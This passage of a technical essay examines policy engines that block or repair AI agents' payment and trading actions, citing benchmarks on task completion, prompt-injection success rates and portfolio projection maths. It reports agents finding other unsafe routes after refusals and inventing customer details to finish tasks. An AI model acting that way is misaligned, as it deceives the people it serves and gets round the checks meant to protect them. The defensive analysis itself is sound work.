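- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute may be random, or it may come from a fixed fallback such as a controller that steers a drone back to safety.
- Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one.
- Masking removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses.

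In symbols, projection solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise dist(a, â) over all â in the feasible set

Here a is the proposed action, â is a candidate correction, and the feasible set contains all actions that satisfy every rule at that moment. If the only rule caps orders at 1,000 shares, the projection of a 1,200-share order is 1,000 shares, so a clamp is the simplest kind of projection. For a language model, the closest equivalent to masking is a payment tool that offers only approved suppliers and accepts no amount above the limit.

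Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone in position. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. All three methods kept the agents safe throughout, whereas agents without protection still broke the safety limits after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, agents using replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions, even though the substitute actions were random. Performance improved further when the agent lost some reward for each intervention. Based on this experience, Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a developer already has a suitable mathematical model of the system.

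That ranking probably doesn't carry over to payments. None of the applications in the survey is financial, and the benchmark measured how well agents learned from thousands of attempts. A random safe action can help an agent learn by giving it new experience, but a company gains nothing from paying a random approved supplier. For payments, the main attraction of projection is that it bases the corrected action on the proposed one.

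One problem with projection does carry over. It usually moves an unsafe action to the edge of the feasible set, which leaves little room for the next step. If the engine cuts an order so that leverage is exactly at the cap of 2, any fall in the price will push leverage over the cap. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that future methods aim for a point some distance inside the edge.

How far the engine must stay from the cap depends on what could happen next. In their framework, an action is safe only if every situation it could lead to is safe and still offers a safe action, and doing nothing usually counts as an action. The engine therefore has to assume a limit on how much the world can change between steps. Suppose the account with 100,000 euros of its owner's money must stay within the leverage cap after a 10% fall in share prices. If the engine allows leverage of only 1.8 at purchase,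 the agent can buy shares for 180,000 euros with 80,000 of debt. After the fall, the shares are worth 162,000 euros, the owner has 82,000, and leverage is 1.98, just within the cap. After a 20% fall, leverage would be 2.25, which exceeds it. The guarantee holds only if prices fall no further than the engine assumes, and no trader can be certain how far a share will fall overnight.

### LeanGuard's theorem and its conditions

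Sankar and colleagues state LeanGuard's machine-checked guarantee as Theorem 1. For every policy and situation, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's logical definition, and the software runs a call only after LeanGuard has allowed it.

The theorem shows that the program that makes the decisions matches the policy's definition in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about the order of events. LeanGuard's rules can test whether something was true at the previous relevant event, whether it has happened at least once, or whether it has held ever since some earlier event. A rule might require, for example, that the customer has approved a refund and has not withdrawn the approval since. A programmer could easily get such a condition slightly wrong, and the proof rules out any mistake that would make the program differ from the definition. Lean checks the proof once, when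 a developer builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay any calls.

This is a guarantee of soundness. LeanGuard's repairs of recorded refusals come with a similar proof, which shows that the policy permits the new call but not that the user would want it.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the outside world unless the facts LeanGuard receives are true, every consequential call passes through it, and the policy is the right one. If any of these conditions fails, money can still go to the wrong place even though the theorem remains correct.

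LeanGuard's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Yes, but no more than 200 euros", and the software records an approval for 450. A payment of 450 euros then matches an unused confirmation, and LeanGuard allows it. The theorem covers whether the confirmation exists and is unused, but not whether the software recorded the conversation correctly.

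A policy engine can block or edit only the calls that reach it, and an agent can cause harm without calling a tool. It might tell someone in accounts that a supplier has changed banks, and that person might then pay a thief. LeanGuard would have no call to check. In Sankar and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's text succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. A rule on sending payments also misses standing orders if the developer forgot that the agent can set them up. Schneider warned of the same problem with rules about messages, since a program may have many ways to send one, some of them well hidden.

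A policy engine cannot guarantee that its policy is right. Suppose a rule is meant to cap payments at 10,000 euros but checks only the number, because its author forgot that the company also pays in pounds. The engine allows a payment of 9,500 pounds, which is 10,925 euros at a rate of 1.15. Such omissions can survive careful review. In the customer-service tests, a language model judge found possible policy violations in 6.5% of conversations in which LeanGuard gave the agent feedback, although LeanGuard had allowed every call the agent carried out. Some of these findings were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements missing from the formal policy.

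Having a language model write the policy and skipping the review would be even riskier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Planning problems are harder to express than a payment limit, so translations of simple financial rules may well be more accurate.

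Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers individual calls, not whole tasks. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found that guarantees from run-time monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. The loss bound for the crypto-trading engine SAE also covers only one step. One study in the review tested agents on transactions. The engine blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes after a refusal. No other study in the review has replicated this result, and Dantas and colleagues expect further research to change most of the field's main figures substantially.

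## What happens after a block

When a policy engine blocks a refund or a supplier payment, the customer or supplier still wants the money. The agent may try again, find a permitted way to finish, hand the task to a person or give up. Findings differ among studies that follow the task to its end on whether blocking makes agents less useful. The effect seems to depend on what the agent would have done without the block and what it learns from the refusal.

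### The cost in unfinished tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested each of their five models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench under three conditions. In the first, nothing checked the agent's calls. In the second, LeanGuard checked them and, when it refused one, reported only that the call had not gone through. In the third, it also identified the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

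| | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out properly | None | 34 | 48 |

Refusal without feedback lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. With feedback, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be chance. The drop came from the shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback, while success on the airline and telephone company tasks rose by about 2.5 points. Part of the drop may come from the shop's overly strict rule, which 158 of the blocked calls broke.

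LeanGuard reduced agents' success at legitimate tasks far more on DTap, the prompt-injection benchmark, where it let them read records but not change them. Their success rate fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The missing permissions account for most of that loss. Agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it. In 810 of these, LeanGuard first intervened to refuse a change that the agent had no authority or approval to make. In another 992, all medical, it had refused to register the patient, so later steps had no patient to refer to.

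Blocking had almost no effect on the completion of legitimate tasks where those tasks rarely required a change. In the telephone company's application, agents completed 75.1% of legitimate tasks without the policy engine and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

In the finance application, success at legitimate tasks fell from 86.7% to zero, and permission to trade would have fixed only part of this. Of the 149 finance tasks lost, 89 failed first for lack of authority or approval. The other 60 failed first because LeanGuard could not determine what a call would do, for example because a market order carried no price. The success rate of direct attacks on the finance agents also fell, from 35.6% to zero, but that figure doesn't measure how many would succeed against an agent that can trade.

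### Blocks that save the task

Blocking can also raise the completion rate, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* with the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's simulated booking software cancels any reservation on request, even one that nobody may cancel under the airline's policy. It reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing is wrong. But the task has failed, because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one and the agent cannot restore the booking. With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

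Reddy and colleagues added four short checks, written in ordinary code, that compare a proposed change with the current records. If a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can plan again. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% over 750 further runs with new random seeds. The improvement came mainly from tasks in which a check had blocked a call, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

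A wrong payment is likewise harder to fix than a blocked one. If the agent sends 12,000 euros to the wrong supplier, the company may never get the money back, whereas a blocked payment can still be corrected and sent an hour later.

One of the four checks, which tests whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, produced nearly all of the gain and was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another was right in only 5% of its refusals. The checks added little in the shop tasks, where the software itself already rejects most forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues let a call through whenever a check crashed, which a payment engine should not do. Success rose not only with GPT-4o mini, an old model, but also with the newer GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they have not repeated the GPT-5.2 experiment.

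LeanGuard's effect on airline tasks was much smaller, perhaps because its agents did less damage to begin with. An engine can only help with tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed. Without a check, LeanGuard's agents made forbidden changes in at least 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%), while Reddy and colleagues' checks refused at least one call in 83 of 250 runs (33%). Some of those refusals were mistakes, but the gap is still large.

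### Many blocks and few safe completions

The most discouraging result comes from Dantas and colleagues' review, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left safe completion below 5% in most settings. They give the finding their lowest grade of certainty. They attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes, which makes it sound as if blocking had badly harmed the agents' performance.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), doesn't show that. Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and shop tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. They counted a task as a safe success only if the agent completed it without a violation. The table gives the share of tasks that were safe successes without a verifier, with a verifier that applied general checks, and with one that also had the company's policy.

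| Model and tasks | No verifier | General checks | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without blocking, and with blocking it stayed the same or rose slightly. The agents completed up to 28.7% of tasks, but nearly always committed a violation along the way. In one shop conversation, the customer didn't want to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated software accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

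The 94% figure applies to only one model, on the shop tasks. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so it could make mistakes that fixed rules would not. GPT-OSS-20B invented details in 93.7% of its shop conversations, counting those with and without a verifier. The verifier therefore presumably missed most of these inventions, and the 94% may cover a narrower set of violations.

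In the study, these agents recovered badly from a refusal. In nearly 85% of interventions, they found no safe alternative and either looped or stalled. The set-ups with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. Some of the extra tokens went to a separate planning step that the plain agent didn't have, so the check alone would use fewer.

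### Telling the agent what to do instead

An agent that isn't told why a call failed may send it again. In LeanGuard's tests, 30% of refusals without feedback were followed by the same call and another refusal. With feedback, that share fell to 22%, and the number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of all distinct refused actions.

Even with feedback, then, more than nine in ten refused actions never went through. That is less bad than it sounds, because many of them shouldn't have. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have put them right:

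| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| One of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| A different amount, payment method or other argument | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, the best response was to drop the action. The engine could have repaired only the 252 calls that were refused over their arguments. Another 298 calls needed an earlier step first, so changing the call would not have helped, but a message naming that step might have.

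Naming the missing step has worked well for agents that write software. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) held back an agent's edits until it had inspected the relevant parts of the program, and told it what it had yet to inspect. On 500 programming tasks, success rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the software around it. Token use fell by up to 12.1% because the agents wasted less effort on unjustified edits. A payment engine could similarly hold a transfer until the agent has opened the delivery record.

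*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prepares alternatives before any call is blocked. A language model first writes a plan for the task as a flowchart. An automated proof tool then checks that every path through the flowchart obeys the rules and that none leads to a dead end. If no version passes after several attempts, the system uses the best one it has. As the agent works, the flowchart shrinks to the steps that remain. A separate monitor checks each call, and when it blocks one, the agent looks in the flowchart for another step.

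If an agent tries to cancel a reservation before checking whether the customer has already taken one of the flights, the monitor blocks the cancellation and the flowchart shows the missing check. For the 12,000-euro invoice, the flowchart could include a branch that refers payments above the limit to the finance director. The agent would then have less reason to try to split it into two payments of 6,000 euros.

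He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% with the best other method. On shop tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%. Soteria's results were weaker on a set of long tasks with files and documents. The same model completed 30.2% of those tasks with no guard, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, which a company that cares mainly about finished work would see as a loss.

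It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from recovery after a block, because the plan also guides the agents throughout. He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, ending with the monitor. When they added it, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, so their finding of no violations applies to the revised rules. Planning also makes each task more expensive. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guard.

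*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, which adds a third verdict for tasks that are partly legitimate. Its guard is a small language model that reads the agent's plan before each step and answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse". If a genuine invoice contains a planted instruction to send another 500 euros to a stranger, and the agent plans to do both, a guard that can only refuse stops the whole task. An "update" verdict sends the plan back with an explanation, so the agent can drop the transfer and still pay the invoice. The guard checks the new plan as well, and the task ends if the plan still fails after three checks. In the prompt-injection tests, 93.4% of plans marked "update" needed only one revision before the guard settled on "proceed" or "refuse".

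Across four agent models, the average success rate of prompt injections fell from 74.5% to 10.4%, and completion of the original tasks rose from 28.5% to 68.6%. When Sun and colleagues placed TS-Guard, an earlier guard model, in the same system with Qwen3-32B as the agent, 4.2% of the attacks hidden in tool results succeeded, but the agent refused to answer in 94.6% of cases and completed only 0.6% of the tasks. With TRIAD's own guard, slightly more attacks succeeded (6.1%), but the agent completed 61.6% of the tasks.

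That trade-off is probably good for a customer-service agent, but even the lower attack rate is too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. TRIAD's guard is a model, so it offers no guarantees, and it slows the agent down because every step needs another model call. A company could use a model of this kind to write the feedback and fixed rules to decide whether to block an action.

### Passing the decision to a person

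Some refused actions need only a person's consent, like the 185 that lacked the customer's approval. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and the current state of the records. Under its policy for DTap, confirmation of a sensitive action also expires after ten minutes, and a second party must review the exact contents of an order.

These conditions protect against outdated approvals, but they make delay a bigger problem. If the relevant records change while the request waits, the approval no longer counts and the agent has to ask again. The balance and holdings in an active account could easily change over a wait like AllPath's median of 8.8 hours.

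The other limit is that reviewers may not pay attention. Sankar and colleagues note that a review shows only that a second party approved the order, which may still be incorrect. The log looks the same whether the reviewer compared the invoice with the delivery record or approved the order without checking. Warnings can fail in the same way. In 2022, a Citigroup trader was able to dismiss a pop-up without scrolling through all of its alerts.

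Poor rules make this more likely. If Reddy and colleagues had sent every refusal by their weakest check to a person, about 19 in 20 would have been false alarms. Someone who has just approved 19 harmless requests has little reason to study the twentieth. If an engine escalates too much, a reviewer may therefore approve a payment the engine was supposed to catch.

The experiments offer little evidence on how attentive people are. In the customer-service tests, language models stood in for both the customers and LeanGuard's approval screen. AllPath's owner approved nearly every stock order, which could mean that the agent proposed good orders or that the owner seldom objected. A company could test this by occasionally adding an incorrect invoice to its approval queue and checking whether anybody rejects it.

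The policy engine also needs a default for when nobody answers. Refusal is the obvious choice for a payment but the wrong one for some trades.

### When refusing makes things worse

In the earlier example, a fall in prices raised an account's leverage to 2.25, above its cap of 2. The account now holds 180,000 euros in shares, of which 80,000 is the owner's own money. Suppose another rule limits each order to 10,000 euros, and the agent proposes to sell that amount of shares to repay debt. Leverage would fall to 2.125, which still breaches the cap.

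An engine that requires the account to comply after every order rejects this sale. It would accept a sale of 20,000 euros, which would bring leverage to exactly 2, but the other rule forbids an order of that size. The account stays at 2.25 and remains exposed to a further fall, although two permitted sales would have brought it into compliance. AllPath's exemption for orders that close an option position avoids one case of this problem.

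Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, offer a more general rule for systems that are already in breach. Their engine tries each proposed action on a copy of a simulated system and compares the breaches before and after. Write S(s) for the set of limits that are in breach in state s, and σᵢ(s) for the size of breach i. An action that leads from state s to state s′ passes if:

S(s′) ⊆ S(s), and

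σᵢ(s′) ≤ max(1.05 σᵢ(s), σᵢ(s) + 0.001) for every i in S(s)

The first condition means the action causes no new breach. The second means no existing breach grows by more than 5%, or by more than 0.001 if the breach is very small. The sale of 10,000 euros passes because it halves the excess over the cap from 0.25 to 0.125 and causes no other breach. A second sale then brings the account into compliance.

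Zhou and colleagues' rule can refuse an action even if it reduces the total amount by which an account exceeds its limits. Suppose an account may hold at most 40,000 euros of any one company's shares. It has 60,000 euros in company A, which is 20,000 too much, and 35,000 in company B. The agent proposes to move 15,000 euros from A to B. A would then be 5,000 over the limit and B 10,000 over, so the total excess would fall from 20,000 to 15,000 euros. An engine that checks only the total would accept the trade, but Zhou and colleagues' rule refuses it because it creates a new breach in B. The agent can instead propose to sell some of A's shares for cash.

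They tested the rule on a simulated power grid with overloaded lines, where a language model had to bring the load back within limits in several steps. They compared four setups, running each seven times on each of three scenarios. The agent succeeded in all 21 runs under their rule, in 9 under the best rule based on a total, in 1 without any engine, and in none when the engine required full compliance after every action. The last result was almost inevitable, because they chose scenarios that need more than one action.

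The total performed better in a broader test of 24 scenarios, each run five times. It led to recovery in 96 of the 120 runs, while Zhou and colleagues' rule did so in all 120 and requiring full compliance did so in none. Their rule also did better than requiring full compliance in a second simulation, of energy use in buildings. None of these tests involved money, though Zhou and colleagues mention financial settlement as a field where agents may face similar problems.

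A financial version would need some changes. The 5% tolerance makes sense for a grid, where the agent can adjust the load only in steps. In our example account, with leverage at 2.25, it would let the agent buy another 1,000 euros' worth of shares with borrowed money, which raises the excess over the cap by exactly 5%. Eight such increases in a row could take leverage to about 2.37. Trades have exact amounts, so a broker could set the tolerance to zero.

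Prices are harder to deal with because an engine can calculate leverage after a sale only at current prices, whereas the simulator reproduces the effect of each action exactly. If the shares fall by 5% after the first sale, leverage rises to about 2.26, slightly higher than before the agent acted. Without the sale, it would have reached 2.41.

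## Repair by reducing or rebalancing amounts

An engine can itself change the amounts in an action instead of refusing it and waiting for the agent's next attempt. This is simple when the action contains a single number. A portfolio is harder because its weights have to add up to 100%, so money the engine takes out of one holding has to go somewhere else.

### Cutting one number

With a for the proposed amount and c for its limit, a clamp is:

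â = min(a, c)

If several limits apply, the engine reduces the order to the lowest one. Suppose an agent proposes to buy 1,200 shares at 50 euros each. One rule allows 1,000 shares per order, another allows 40,000 euros per order, which is 800 shares, and the account has enough cash for 900. The engine reduces the order to 800 shares. It needs no special software for this, and anyone who knows the limits can work out the result in advance.

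Clamping is riskier when the limit is a minimum. If a broker accepts only orders of 10 shares or more and the agent proposes 8, raising the order to 10 spends more than anyone requested. An engine can avoid this by rejecting orders below the minimum and never raising an amount.

### A portfolio worked by hand

Suppose an agent drafts a portfolio with 60% in fund A, 30% in fund B and 10% in fund C, and a rule caps each fund at 45%. Cutting A to 45% leaves weights that add up to 85%. Dividing them all by 0.85 restores the total to 100% but raises A to 53%, which breaks the cap again. The engine has to keep A at 45% and put the remaining 15% elsewhere.

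Euclidean projection picks the permitted portfolio with the smallest sum of squared changes. With d for the draft weights and w for the corrected ones, the problem is:

minimise Σ(wᵢ − dᵢ)² subject to Σwᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 0.45

Squaring makes one large change add more to the total than two smaller changes of the same combined size, so the solution with the smallest total adds 0.075 to both B and C. The correction distance is the square root of that total, √(0.15² + 0.075² + 0.075²), or 0.184.

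The engine could also divide the 0.15 in proportion to the draft, so that B stays three times as large as C. Or it could leave the money in cash.

| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Cash | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Euclidean projection | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Proportional rescaling | 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.1375 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Excess to cash | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.212 |

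Projection and proportional rescaling both buy more of B and C than the agent asked for. In an account of 100,000 euros, projection raises the holding in C from 10,000 to 17,500 euros. If C is a volatile fund and the agent deliberately kept that holding small, this adds substantial risk. Proportional rescaling raises C only to 13,750 euros but puts more into B than projection does. Moving the excess to cash buys no extra B or C, but it has the largest distance of the three repairs because the formula treats cash like any other asset.

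If the engine adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, all three repairs tie at 0.30. Whoever picks the distance measure is therefore deciding where a customer's money goes, even if they are a programmer who thinks of it as a technical setting.

The repair also depends on which funds are available. If the engine can use 16 funds instead of three, Euclidean projection spreads the 0.15 evenly over the other 15, giving 45% in A, 31% in B, 11% in C and 1% in each of 13 funds that the agent never mentioned. The distance falls to 0.155, which makes this a better repair by that measure.

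Proportional rescaling can also go wrong when a second fund reaches the cap. With a draft of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, both methods end at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which makes the smallest holding five times what the agent proposed.

### Projecting a model's portfolio onto the limits

*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested projection on portfolios that language models drafted from a list of 16 exchange-traded funds. The funds cover bonds, real estate, gold, and shares from several regions and industries. Each scenario combines one of three investor profiles with one of eight prompts that push the model towards a familiar investing mistake. One prompt tells the model to strongly prefer a technology fund.

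Every profile has five limits, which Kukreja and colleagues chose as plausible examples and did not take from any regulation:

| Limit | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volatility | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average yearly fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Concentration index | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest single fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

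Volatility measures how much the portfolio's value swings. The concentration index is the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1 if all the money is in one fund and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n funds, so a limit of 0.12 requires at least nine funds.

If a draft breaks any limit, the engine solves this problem:

minimise Σ(wᵢ − dᵢ)² + λ wᵀΣw

subject to:

- Σwᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0
- √(wᵀΣw) ≤ volatility limit
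- Σ wᵢ feeᵢ ≤ fee limit
- Σ wᵢ² ≤ concentration limit
- every fund and every sector within its own limit

In wᵀΣw, Σ is a table of how volatile each fund is and how strongly the funds move together. The extra term in the first line, with λ set to 0.002, steers the solution slightly towards lower volatility, so the result is close to the nearest portfolio but not exactly it.

These limits are convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. This ensures there is one best answer and that standard software can find it, here in about 61 milliseconds on average. Many ordinary rules lack this property. For example, if each holding must be either zero or at least 5%, blending a portfolio that has none of a fund with one that has 6% can produce a forbidden 3% holding. Such rules require a slower search, and two very different portfolios may be equally close.

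The test used 21 scenarios, seven per profile, and three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. None of them is a leading model today. Each model drafted every portfolio in three ways: by answering directly, by criticising and revising its own answer, and by producing five candidates from which the system kept the one that broke the limits least. This produced 189 drafts in total.

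Of the 189 drafts, 127 (67.2%) broke at least one limit. The rate was 81% for direct answers, 67% after self-criticism and 54% with five candidates. The profile mattered more than the drafting method: all 63 conservative drafts broke a limit, compared with about half of the others. With five candidates, one of the 21 aggressive drafts broke a limit.

After projection, no portfolio broke a limit. This follows mostly from the method, since the solver searches only for portfolios within the limits, but it also shows that a solution existed in all 189 cases and that the software found it. Solvers work to a tolerance and can stop slightly outside a limit, so Kukreja and colleagues set theirs to aim 0.2 percentage points inside the fund and sector limits. If the concentration index was still marginally too high, the engine moved a little money from the largest holding to a cheap, diversified fund.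 An engine that uses a solver should also run its ordinary rule check on every result.

### Whether a small correction preserves intent

The median correction distance was 0.066, which Kukreja and colleagues take as a sign that projection typically preserves the intent of the original portfolio. But the median evidently counts the 62 compliant drafts, which the engine doesn't change, as corrections of zero, so about three-quarters of the drafts that needed correction moved by more than 0.066.

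The median also obscures the larger distances for conservative investors, which averaged roughly 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the model and drafting method. For aggressive profiles, the distance was often close to zero.

In a 16-fund account of 100,000 euros, a distance of 0.066 means that the engine moves between about 4,700 and 13,200 euros from some funds to others. The lower figure applies if it moves money from one fund to one other, and the higher figure if it changes all 16 holdings by the same amount. A distance of 0.46 means that it moves at least 32,500 euros.

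One conservative draft held 80% in three bond funds and 20% in two share funds. It broke the rules because 60% was in a single bond fund. The list contains only those three bond funds, and the concentration limit of 0.12 caps their combined share at about 56%. Any permitted repair therefore puts at least 44% into shares, real estate and gold, more than twice as much as the draft had. The volatility limit still applies, so the result may be reasonably safe, but it would be very different from what a customer who wanted mostly bonds had in mind.

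The correction distance in this case is at least 0.36, which is large enough to serve as a warning. Kukreja and colleagues suggest telling the user when a correction is large, which seems sensible. Small distances are a harder problem, because the formula doesn't include what the funds contain. Moving 5% of the account from one bond fund to another has a distance of 0.07, and so does moving 5% from a bond fund to emerging-market shares. If a customer has asked the agent to avoid energy companies and nobody has turned that wish into a rule, a repair that adds 1% in an energy fund produces only a very small distance. Conversely, moving 30% of an account between two funds that track the same index produces a distance of 0.42 but changes almost nothing for the investor.

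Kukreja and colleagues also compared each sector's share before and after the repair, and found that most changed little. This is better evidence than the distance alone, because it partly accounts for what the funds contain. They did not ask investors or advisers whether the corrected portfolios were acceptable, and they left trading costs and taxes out of the calculation.

It is also unclear whose intent the repair should preserve. In this test, the prompts push the model towards a mistake, such as chasing energy shares for fear of missing out, and the drafts reflect it. The nearest permitted portfolio keeps as much of that mistake as the limits allow. Projection can't distinguish a customer's considered preference from a bias the model picked up.

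A small distance therefore shows only that the engine changed the amounts slightly. To measure more than that, the distance would have to include a small penalty for swaps between similar funds and a large one for swaps into funds the customer doesn't want, and someone would have to set those penalties for each customer.

### Limits that shrink as risk rises

The limits in BiasMix-Finance are fixed for each profile. SAE, the crypto-trading engine described earlier, recalculates its limits for every order. Borjigin and colleagues start from a default budget B₀ and multiply it by three factors:

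B = B₀ · g(market) · h(account) · q(trust)

The first factor tightens the budget when markets are volatile or thin, the second when there are losses or collateral is low, and the third when there are doubts about the agent's software. The engine then projects the order onto the resulting limits. If every quantity has a separate limit, this projection clamps each quantity to its limit.

In the earlier example of a request for five times leverage, the agent also asks to use half of the available budget and accepts a price up to 0.80% worse than the quoted one. SAE cuts the leverage to 1, the budget share to 20% and the price tolerance to 0.30%. If the budget share is the part of a 10,000-dollar account put up as collateral, the position shrinks from 25,000 dollars to 2,000, which is 8% of the requested size, in the same direction. An agent that reads the result only as "order placed" would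 be badly wrong about the size of its position.

Borjigin and colleagues also show how the limits in such a case come about. The circumstances are the same, except that a monitor has also raised an alert for prompt injection. The account factor doesn't appear in the calculation:

| | Default | Market factor | Trust factor | Computed limit | Limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
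| Budget share | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The computed leverage limit is 0.5, but the engine raises it to 1, possibly because trading platforms generally don't offer leverage below 1. Distrust of the agent therefore doesn't reduce its leverage, since the limit without the trust factor would also have been 1 (3 × 1/3). The trust factor still reduces the budget share from 0.50 to 0.20.

Raising a limit this way is the same mistake as raising an order of 8 shares to 10. The engine calculated that leverage of 0.5 was safe, then permitted twice as much. It could instead have refused the order or halved the budget share from 0.20 to 0.10, since a share of 0.10 at leverage of 1 gives the same exposure as a share of 0.20 at leverage of 0.5.

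### What the loss bound covers

Borjigin and colleagues prove a limit on how much a budgeted order can lose in one step. Write e for the exposure that an order creates, ℓ(e) for the loss, and B for the budget, now as a single number that caps the size of e. They assume that the loss is smooth in a specific sense: changing the exposure by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. Then:

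ℓ(e) − ℓ(0) ≤ L · ‖e‖ ≤ L · B

If the price can move by at most 10% in one step, L is 0.1. A $2,000 position can then lose at most $200 more than no position, while the original $25,000 position could have lost $2,500.

A second inequality compares the corrected exposure ê with the requested one:

ℓ(ê) − ℓ(e) ≤ L · ‖ê − e‖

The corrected order can do worse than the request by at most L times the correction distance. In our example the distance is 23,000 dollars, so if the price moved 10% in the agent's favour, the customer would miss a gain of 2,300 dollars on the part of the order that was cut. This limit gives some support to the idea that small corrections are harmless, but only if the distance measures money at risk. The distance in BiasMix-Finance doesn't, because it treats bonds and emerging-market shares alike.

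Both results depend on L, which no one knows in advance. If the price falls by 30% in one step, the loss on $2,000 is $600. The bound also applies to each step separately, so losses can add up over a series of orders that all stay within budget.

The smoothness assumption fails when an exchange can liquidate a position, which means closing it by force because the collateral no longer covers the losses. Ignoring fees and safety margins, a position with leverage of 5 loses all its collateral when the price falls by 20%, and one with leverage of 4.9 does so when the price falls by 20.4%. If the price drops by 20.2% and then recovers fully, the first position is liquidated, while the second stays open and loses nothing. No reasonable value of L would cover such a large difference in outcome from a 0.1 difference in leverage.

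Borjigin and colleagues say that the bound excludes liquidation, which they examine by replaying market data instead. No position was liquidated in that replay, even without SAE, so it provides no evidence about SAE's effect on liquidation. An engine could address liquidation more directly by limiting leverage so that only an unusually large fall in price would trigger it. At SAE's leverage limit of 1 for extreme markets, the price of a purchased position would have to fall nearly to zero.

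### Repairs that only reduce

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ARC*, describe a trading system that combines the target holdings of four strategies, such as following a trend or betting on its reversal, and then adjusts the result to the rules of each market. On paper, the adjustment is a projection with an added charge for trading. With r for the requested holdings and p for the current ones, it solves:

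minimise ‖h − r‖² + λ ‖h − p‖₁ over all permitted holdings h

The second term adds up the absolute changes from the current holdings. It saves on fees, but it also changes requests that break no rule, so the engine is not transparent. Suppose λ is 0.04 and the account holds 20% in a share. If the strategies request 30%, the formula gives 28%, and if they request 21%, the holding stays at 20%. This may be fine in a system whose owner chose the trade-off, but it would confuse an agent that expects permitted orders to go through as written.

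In practice, Chen and colleagues use a faster method and keep the exact projection for audits. The fast method goes through the rules in a fixed order:

1. Remove orders that can't trade now, and short positions where the market forbids them.
2. Cut each holding to its own limit.
3. Cut total exposure and leverage to their limits.
4. Set aside the required cash.
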